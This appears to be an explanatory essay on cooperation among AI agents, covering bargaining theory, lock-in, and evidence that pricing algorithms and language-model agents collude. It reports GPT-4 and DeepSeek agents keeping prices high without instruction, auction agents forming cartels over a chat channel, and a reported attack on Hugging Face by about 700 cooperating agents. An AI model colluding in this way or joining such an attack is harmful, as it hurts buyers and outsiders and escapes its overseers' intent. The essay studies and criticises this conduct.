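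When alignment succeeds, the principal and the agent have purely common interests, which Dafoe and colleagues call an edge case among cooperation problems. They think alignment researchers have therefore paid too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. But alignment is often necessary for cooperation between principals, even though it isn't sufficient. For example, a supplier can't rely on a shop's promise if the shop can't rely on its own agent to carry it out.

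### From one owner to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that a world with one principal and one powerful system would not last. They call this case "single/single" delegation and the case of many people with many systems "multi/multi". Once somebody can reliably direct a powerful system, they expect four pressures to turn the first case into the second:

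- Outsiders want a share of the control because so much depends on the system.
- The creators, who agreed on how to build it, disagree about how to use it.
- The creators can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups see what is possible and build their own.

The history of language models fits this well. Companies sell access to almost anyone who will pay, and rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leader. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days.

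People might still handle a multi/multi world well. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view, in which human institutions can manage powerful systems without new technical tools. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger, and engineers developed the internet's shared protocols without a formal hierarchy. On the pessimistic view, events may move too fast for institutions to respond. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs interacted and American share prices plunged within minutes.

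The flash crash also supports part of the optimistic view, because prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. But that institution worked only because people had built it beforehand and it acted as quickly as the traders' programs. This fits Critch and Krueger's conclusion that it is wise to work out technical solutions before the world needs them, though they don't predict which view will prove right.

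### What perfect bargainers still lose

The argument from capability has a different weakness, which appears even in a very simple deal. A seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them but can only guess what it is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any way of bargaining could meet four conditions:

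- The two sides' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

They proved that this is impossible if the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. The theorem covers every procedure, including haggling, sealed bids and mediation, because a mediator could imitate any of them by asking both sides for their true values and then playing their strategies for them. The proof therefore only has to check procedures in which both sides do best by being honest. Smarter bargainers would face the same limit, because the theorem already assumes that both sides play perfectly.

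In the standard example of this difficulty, the seller's cost *c* (what she loses by giving up the object) and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, measured in thousands of pounds.

1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6. Half of all pairs have a value above the cost, and the average gap between the two is then 1/3.
2. A buyer with value *v* should get the object whenever the cost is below *v*, which has probability *v*. Another buyer, who values it slightly more, by Δ, could pretend to have value *v*. She would pay the same and gain *v*Δ more than the first buyer. To keep her honest, the procedure must let a buyer's gain rise at rate *v*. That makes the gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6.
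3. The same reasoning applies to the seller, who must also gain 1/6 on average.
4. Honesty on both sides therefore costs 2/6, but trade produces only 1/6. Somebody else would have to supply the missing 1/6.

The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that a party will be fully honest only if it gets the entire gain from trade, and that two parties can't both get all of it.

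Without outside money, the best procedure gives up the sales with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's must average at least 1/2 over the sales that go ahead. If sales go ahead only when the gap is at least *d*, the average gap is *d* + (1 − *d*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *d* is 1/4. So the object should change hands only if the buyer values it at least 1/4 (£250) more than the seller does. Seven in 16 of the worthwhile sales then fail, but because these are the smaller ones, the average gain falls only from 1/6 to 9/64, a loss of about 16 per cent.

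In a simple game that achieves this, each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for £250 plus two thirds of her cost, and the buyer offers £83 plus two thirds of his value.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | £700 | £450 | £550 | Sale at £500 |
| £500 | £700 | £583 | £550 | No sale, and a gain of £200 lost |

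In the second row, both traders would have been happy with a price of £600. Neither made a mistake, because a trader who was always honest would do worse on average.

A clever intermediary can make things worse. If the two can trade only through a broker who maximizes profit, the broker arranges a sale only when the gap is at least £500. A quarter of the worthwhile sales then go ahead, producing half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of that. If AI agents trade on a platform whose owner sets the rules, more capable software could help the owner find this policy.

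### How much room does the theorem leave?

The theorem doesn't imply that bargaining usually collapses. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the possible gain, whatever the two sides' values are likely to be, though in some cases it achieves hardly more than half.

Large markets lose much less of the possible gain from trade. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a procedure that gives up at most the least profitable trade. With 20 profitable trades, it achieves at least 95 per cent of the possible gain. This supports the Coasean view where AI agents can bring many buyers and sellers together, but not for two governments, or a factory with only one possible supplier. But for public goods, larger groups can do worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that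 the chance of funding a worthwhile project can fall towards zero as the group grows, if only each member knows what the project is worth to them and anyone can refuse to take part.

Figueroa (2026) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that hidden information is itself a transaction cost in Coase's tradition. Coase's reasoning can therefore be correct even though easier searching and messaging would remove only some transaction costs.

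Machines could get round the theorem by making hidden information checkable. If sellers could prove their costs, those with the highest costs would do so to justify a high price. Buyers would then assume that a silent seller had lower costs, so those with the next highest costs would prove theirs too, and eventually nearly everyone would. Showing an AI agent's instructions wouldn't be enough, because a buyer willing to pay £700 could tell its agent to "pay up to £600". A useful proof has to rest on something harder to fake, such as audited accounts. Greater skill at bargaining doesn't provide the tools for this, so someone has to build them.

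### Training for a world that doesn't react

Trivedi and colleagues challenge what they see as an implicit assumption in AI development, that greater capability will bring cooperation, as it brought better reasoning and coding. A strategy that did well in training may stop working once people and other machines adapt to the new system.

The proof supports only a limited version of this claim. Suppose making a restaurant-booking agent slightly more aggressive would win its users five extra tables a night if restaurants behaved as before. If restaurants respond by overbooking and users lose two tables as a result, they still gain three overall. If they lose eight, they end up with three fewer than before, although tests on old data keep showing an improvement. The proof adds a positive direct effect to a negative effect from other people's reactions. It assumes that the reactions hurt the system's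 owner and are strong enough to outweigh the direct gain, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. It doesn't show how often these assumptions hold. Reactions can also help, as when a car that always keeps left becomes easier for other drivers to predict.

Trivedi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that even a highly capable system could not simply predict how everyone would react to it. They give three reasons: a widely used new system creates situations without precedent, the number of possible reactions is enormous, and people may change their behaviour because of the prediction itself. The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can, under fairly general conditions, still come true after people have reacted to it. For example, a forecaster who expects voters to react to a published election forecast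 can look for the figure that will be right once they have reacted.

Several different forecasts may each come true if people believe them. For example, drivers will keep to whichever side of the road they expect others to use. In harder cases, one stable pattern is much better than another. The more persuasive part of Trivedi and colleagues' argument is that a widely used system can tip a whole society into a worse stable pattern, even if it does exactly what its makers intended. Good predictions don't prevent this unless whoever uses the system also wants to avoid it.

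The cited evidence that scale won't improve cooperation is thin. It comes from a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues, in which language models retaliated unforgivingly and coordinated badly. But the study mainly tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, and it coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

Trivedi and colleagues argue more persuasively that competition may not weed out uncooperative systems. It can do so when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating, but many AI agents deal with strangers and can return under another name. Laws already constrain what machines do, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that a capable system can find gaps in the rules faster than regulators close them. They add that legal liability after a crash was not enough to make cars safe, and that manufacturers also had to design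 in seat belts and crumple zones. That comparison supports building some safeguards into AI systems, but it also shows that regulation can lead to such designs.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI systems into three types in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete or to check each other.

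In one test, language models trained on different countries' driving conventions had to make way for an ambulance. They failed to coordinate much more often than models without that training, even though each had learned its own country's rules correctly and all had the goal of letting the ambulance through.

The three types give a way to check how much the objection gets right:

| Failure | Example | Would faithfulness to each owner prevent it? | Would greater capability prevent it? |
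|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Cars pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance | No | Often, if the agents can communicate or share a convention |
| Conflict | Buyer and seller lose a good deal by bluffing | No, because each owner wants the better price | Only if it also makes claims checkable or promises binding |
| Collusion | Two shops' pricing programs keep prices high | No, because both owners profit | No, and it may make collusion easier |

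The objection is strongest for miscoordination. A capable agent can notice that its partner follows a different convention, ask about it and adapt, provided there is time. Drivers may have only a second or two to react to an ambulance, which is why they learn a rule in advance. The objection is weaker for conflict, where the problem is a lack of trustworthy information and binding promises, not a lack of intelligence. Collusion is successful cooperation among the agents involved, so making them better at cooperating does not prevent it.

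### Can cooperation wait for later AI?

Even if cooperation needs special effort, that effort might not be urgent. The case for waiting is that good alignment researchers are scarce, and that cooperative skill is of little use to people, or even dangerous, in a system with the wrong goals. If researchers solve alignment first, they could then ask trustworthy and far more capable systems to work on treaties, contracts and institutions, and those systems might finish in weeks work that would take people decades.

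Dafoe and colleagues reply that, other things being equal, earlier work on cooperation is better. Cooperation depends on established vocabularies, precedents, protocols and institutions, and every AI system people adopt helps to establish them. Dafoe and colleagues worry that society could accidentally lock in poor equilibria.

Suppose 100 companies' agents use the same message format, and each company gains 1 for every other company its agent can deal with. A better format would raise that gain to 1.5, but agents using different formats can't understand each other. A company that switches alone would see its total gain fall from 99 to 0. Switching is worthwhile only once at least 40 of the other 99 have switched, so everyone may keep the worse format forever.

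The internet protocols that Critch and Krueger mention as a success also illustrate the danger of lock-in. Engineers completed a new version of the internet's addressing system in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses, yet roughly half of Google's users still connect with the old version. Lock-in isn't always permanent. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, but its government could order everyone to switch at once. AI agents that deal with each other across borders have no such authority above them.

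Another difficulty with waiting is that some of the hardest cooperation problems, including how fast competing companies should develop trustworthy systems, arise before those systems exist. A machine might draft a treaty in an afternoon, but governments would still need time to decide whether to trust it and one another, as in the talks on sharing viruses and vaccines.

Alignment probably deserves priority when the same researchers could work on either alignment or cooperation, because owners can't make reliable commitments through agents they don't control. Research on mediators and bargaining procedures can more safely be left to future systems, since a better version can usually replace a worse one later. But research on how agents identify themselves, whom they answer to and what records they keep can't safely wait. Companies are already making these choices, whether or not anyone has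 studied them, and the choices will be much harder to change once millions of agents depend on them.

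## When does cooperation between machines do harm?

Premise 5 of the argument is that better cooperative capabilities do more good than harm overall. Dafoe and colleagues discuss three dangers that could make it false. Those who cooperate can hurt the people they leave out. The abilities that make agreements possible are also useful for making threats and deceiving others. And cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry, so it may be hard to improve cooperation without strengthening those too.

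### Two sellers and eighteen buyers

Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them £4 to supply. Competition keeps the price at £4, and 18 people buy one each day. If both charge £5, only 10 people buy.

| | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|
| Seller A | +£5 |
| Seller B | +£5 |
| The 10 people who still buy | −£10 |
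| The 8 people who stop buying | −£4 |
| Everyone together | −£4 |

The ten remaining buyers pay £1 more each, and the sellers receive all of it. The other eight, who would have paid between £4 and £5, lose about 50p each on average, and nobody gains what they lose. In total, the buyers lose £14, the sellers gain £10, and welfare falls by £4.

The higher price is a Pareto improvement if only the sellers count as parties, but not if the buyers count too. The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma, which protects the buyers. A seller who drops to £4.99 takes all the customers and earns nearly £10 instead of £5. If the rival then goes back to £4 for good, the formula for repeated games gives a threshold of (10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = 0.5, so the high price lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Anything that helps the sellers notice price cuts and respond quickly makes it easier for them to cooperate,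 which in this case harms the buyers.

Societies forbid many other kinds of cooperation for similar reasons. Dafoe and colleagues mention students who share answers in an exam and scientific journal reviewers who ask for payment. They add that reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trust each other.

### Abilities with two uses

Coercion means getting something from someone through threats or force. Each of the four cooperative capabilities can serve it:

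| Capability | Use in cooperation | Use in coercion or deception |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Finding a deal the other side wants | Finding the other side's weak points |
| Communication | Sending true messages that others believe | Sending false messages that others believe |
| Commitment | Making a promise credible | Making a threat credible |
| Institutions | Setting rules that benefit everyone | Securing obedience to a few |

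Commitment is the clearest example of the problem, because the device that makes a promise believable in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a blackmail threat just as believable. Suppose A threatens to destroy something worth 10 to B unless B pays 4. A would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so B can refuse and expect A to back down. But if A can bind itself to carry out the threat, B does better to pay 4 than to lose 10.

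Designers also can't simply remove coercion, because some cooperation depends on it. People who sign a contract accept in advance a penalty for breaking it, and groups that can punish free riders often contribute more. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has plausibly driven the growth of cooperation, as in the theory that war favoured altruism. They suggest that strong competition between groups might also be a good way to train cooperative machines, but such training could teach the machines to defeat outsiders too. Rivalry isn't always necessary, since contracts and mediators got selfish language models to cooperate without it.

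### How programs learned to punish price cuts

Pricing is where researchers have studied harmful cooperation between machines most closely. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method from 1989 that works like this:

1. The program looks at the prices both sellers charged recently.
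2. For each price it could charge next, it has an estimate of the profit that will follow, with later profits counting for less.
3. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.
4. It then corrects the estimate for the price it chose.

The correction is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

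where α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

The two shops show how this can lead to high prices. Let δ be 0.9. Charging £5 forever brings each seller 5 a day, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A price cut brings about 10 today. If the rival doesn't react, tomorrow's situation is still worth at least 50, so the cut is worth at least 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, and the program learns to cut. But suppose the rival has learned to respond by charging £4 for two days before returning to £5. Tomorrow's situation is then worth 0.9² × 50 = 40.5, so the cut is worth only about 46, and the program learns to keep its price at £5.

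In the experiments, the programs learned to punish price cuts for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices. They did this by trial and error, without instructions to collude or any way to communicate. Prices ended up well above the competitive level, though usually somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four.

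The punishments are important evidence because high prices alone could result from a mistake. In an earlier study, programs that had no memory, and so couldn't punish anyone, also raised prices by holding back output. They had probably just failed to learn the best strategy, and a business would soon replace such software.

Calvano and colleagues let their programs run for as long as they needed, typically hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need centuries to complete that many rounds, although prices started to rise much earlier. The experiment showed that collusion without communication was possible, but not that it was likely in real shops.

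### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which ones bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changes occurred within four weeks. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that about a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

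A station might buy software because its business is already changing, so comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of support from the brand's headquarters, which should depend less on local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, its price minus its costs, by about 15 per cent.

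Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should help stations without local competitors too, and only stations with competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted automated pricing, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. Clark and Ershov also found that stations in these fully automated markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, while their response to price rises didn't change. Stations match price cuts under normal competition too, but that would not normally raise margins.

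The effect on drivers is smaller than these percentages suggest. A 40 per cent increase in a margin of 8 cents a litre adds about 3 cents to the price. The study also relies on behaviour to identify adoption, and can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. Still, the study is the strongest evidence so far that automated pricing can weaken competition outside a simulation.

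### Language models and the fear of price wars

Language models can collude without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

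Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower under the other version, which included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Each version had only 21 runs, but the difference in prices was very clear.

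The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's explanation may not match what drives its choices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so the concern is probably only part of the explanation.

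Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Their market is still much simpler than a real one, but the results show how owners could end up with collusive prices by accident, especially since ChatGPT, when asked, replied that it would not help a seller collude.

Agents that can talk may collude more openly. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being asked. The agents' only goal was to maximise profit, so the result is weak evidence about how models with broader instructions would behave. Cartels can divide up a market instead of fixing a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different products without communicating.

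Harmful cooperation also happens outside markets. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

### Collusion is easier among similar sellers

The experiments with GPT-4 mostly paired very similar agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

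| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to price data | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, so it has more reason to cut its price. A seller with poor data can't tell when its rival has cut prices, so it can't threaten to respond. The higher figure with three sellers is surprising, and may arise partly because a third seller lowers the competitive price used as the baseline.

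Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed above the competitive level even when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Most of the mixed pairs here also charged somewhat more than the competitive price, so the two sets of results differ mainly in how much of the price increase remains when the agents differ. Real markets with many sellers and varied software are probably safer than the first experiments suggested, but that doesn't apply to a town with two petrol stations that buy the same pricing software.

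### What courts can and cannot reach

American lawsuits have mostly concerned companies that use the same pricing software. In October 2022, tenants brought the first case against landlords who used RealPage software to set rents. More than 40 similar complaints followed, according to Mondaq's *Weighing The Cost*. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. A proposed judgment would bar one of them, Willow Bridge, from using pricing tools that draw on competitors' private data, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. In 2026, New Jersey passed a law that regulates rent-setting software.

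Courts disagree about how much independence a company must give up before sharing software becomes an illegal agreement. Guests of casino hotels in Las Vegas claimed that the hotels' shared software had raised room rates. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because the hotels could ignore the software's suggestions. In March 2026, the guests asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. *From The Strip To SCOTUS* (Brenner, 2026) explains their argument.

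On 29 July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against hotels in Atlantic City. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* reports that the judges relied on allegations that the hotels had supplied private data knowing that competitors would benefit from it, and had kept rates high in conditions that would normally lead to price cuts. The ruling doesn't establish that the hotels colluded.

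Newer lawsuits make the same complaint about other industries. In June 2026, drivers in California accused petrol station operators, including Walmart and BP, of using an AI tool to inflate prices (PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026). In November, two ticket buyers accused major American airlines of keeping fares high by sharing pricing information through a common data hub (Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*). Neither accusation has been proven so far.

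In all these cases, companies shared something. According to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, courts are less receptive to antitrust claims when a program uses only public information or a company's own data. The programs in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues had only that kind of information. Two shops could each buy a pricing agent, give it an innocent instruction and end up with collusive prices without any agreement for a court to find.

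Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could examine the rules in pricing software's code, whereas an understanding between people leaves no such record. This doesn't work for language models, because no line of their code tells them to punish a price cut. Clark and Ershov also suggest testing pricing software in simulated markets before or during its use. Regulators can still do this with language models, since they only have to observe the program's behaviour. It is hard to decide which responses to forbid, though, because a shop has to be free to match a lower price.

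### Do broad gains in cooperation help on the whole?

Collusion shows that better cooperation can do harm, but it doesn't show that harm is the usual result. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare, and they give three arguments for this.

**Cooperators gain directly.** By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that the direct gains will often be larger. But the harm can exceed the gains, as with the two shops, where the sellers gain 10 and the buyers lose 14. The argument therefore depends on how common such cases are. If an ordinary deal adds 2 to total welfare and a cartel subtracts 4, more cooperation raises total welfare only if cartels make up less than a third of the new arrangements.

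The word "broadly" in the hypothesis matters because buyers can cooperate too. Suppose the 18 buyers form a group that signs a year's contract with whichever shop is cheaper. A shop that cuts its price then wins a year of sales before its rival can take any back. If a pound next week is worth 95p today, the sellers could easily sustain the high price when a cut won customers for only one week, since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.5. With a year's contract, the figure falls to 0.95⁵², or about 0.07, which is below the threshold, so collusion fails. The group can also reserve the low price for its members, so buyers aren't tempted to free ride.

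AI agents could make it easy for buyers to organise. But sellers are ahead, since there are few of them and they already use pricing software. Giving every buyer an agent isn't enough if the agents are easy to manipulate. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), who found that platforms and sellers can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

Dafoe and colleagues hope that improvements in coercion will cancel out while improvements in cooperation add up. The cancelling would work as it does in chess, where neither player gains much of an advantage if both train. It works best when coercion only moves wealth between parties of similar strength. Even then, each party uses resources to get better at coercion.

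The blackmail example shows a more serious weakness, because equal ability to commit can lead to the worst result for both sides. B can protect itself by committing never to pay, as long as A learns of this before it makes its own commitment. If both commit at the same time, B doesn't pay, A carries out the threat, and they lose 11 between them. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 as a commitment race, in which each side hurries to commit before the other does.

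For destructive weapons, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence, and point out that the world hasn't seen more destruction since nuclear weapons were invented. But that is a single case covering about 80 years, and it included several near misses. Deterrence can make wars rarer and still raise the expected damage. If wars became a tenth as common but 20 times as destructive, the expected damage would double. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked, which is much harder with anonymous software than with missiles.

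**Larger cooperative groups have replaced smaller ones.** Human history resembles the major transitions in evolution, with tribes giving way to cities, states and worldwide trade. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that cooperation favours larger and more inclusive groups. Recent history gives their argument some support. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, helped by trade, science and vaccination campaigns that no small group could have organised.

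But the survival of large groups mainly shows that they were good at surviving, and many grew by conquering their neighbours. The Atlantic slave trade, which lasted for centuries and forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, needed merchants, shipowners, insurers and governments to cooperate across three continents. The growth of groups can't support the hypothesis unless we also count what happened to the people outside them or at the bottom of them.

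### What would refute the hypothesis?

The hypothesis is only that broad gains "tend" to help, so a single cartel can't refute it. In the case of the German petrol stations, the sellers gained a new ability but the drivers did not, so it isn't a clear counterexample either. It does show that gains may not be broad in practice.

A fair test would give comparable agents to both sides of many markets and measure everyone's gains and losses, including those of people who end up not buying. If total welfare usually fell, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers could test threats similarly, by improving every agent's ability to make commitments and counting how often agents carry out destructive ones. They would need to define "broadly distributed" beforehand. Otherwise a defender could dismiss every bad result by saying the gains hadn't been broadly distributed.

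No such test seems to exist yet. Dafoe and colleagues say that the answer depends on the social context and call it an open question. Their arguments make the hypothesis plausible where the affected people have similar power and can join in, but much less plausible where a few well-organised parties face many scattered ones.

### Which abilities favour cooperation?

To limit these risks, researchers could concentrate on abilities that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, may be one such ability, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. This protects an agent only if it notices that listening makes it worse off, so it doesn't help someone who never discovers a lie. It also doesn't protect buyers when two sellers' agents are talking to each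 other.

Tools that verify claims can do harm, although they seem safer because they help honest parties more than liars. They could prevent a war between two governments that fear each other's weapons, but reliable information can also help sellers maintain a cartel. Germany's rule that petrol stations must disclose their prices was meant to help drivers, but it also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, limiting one seller's access to price data cut the increase in prices by about two thirds. Whether verification is desirable depends on what it verifies and who can see the result.

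Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts, favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. One good reason to think so is that a person can refuse a contract that makes them worse off, whereas a threat doesn't require the victim's consent. But being able to refuse protects only those who are asked to sign. Two sellers could use an enforceable contract to keep prices high, so courts refuse to enforce such contracts. Automatic contracts between AI agents would need a similar limit, because software that enforces any agreement would also enforce a cartel's.

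Developers can also try to change how agents are disposed to act. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's pricing responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A seller has little reason to add that instruction because it would lower profits, so the model's developer or a regulator would have to require it.
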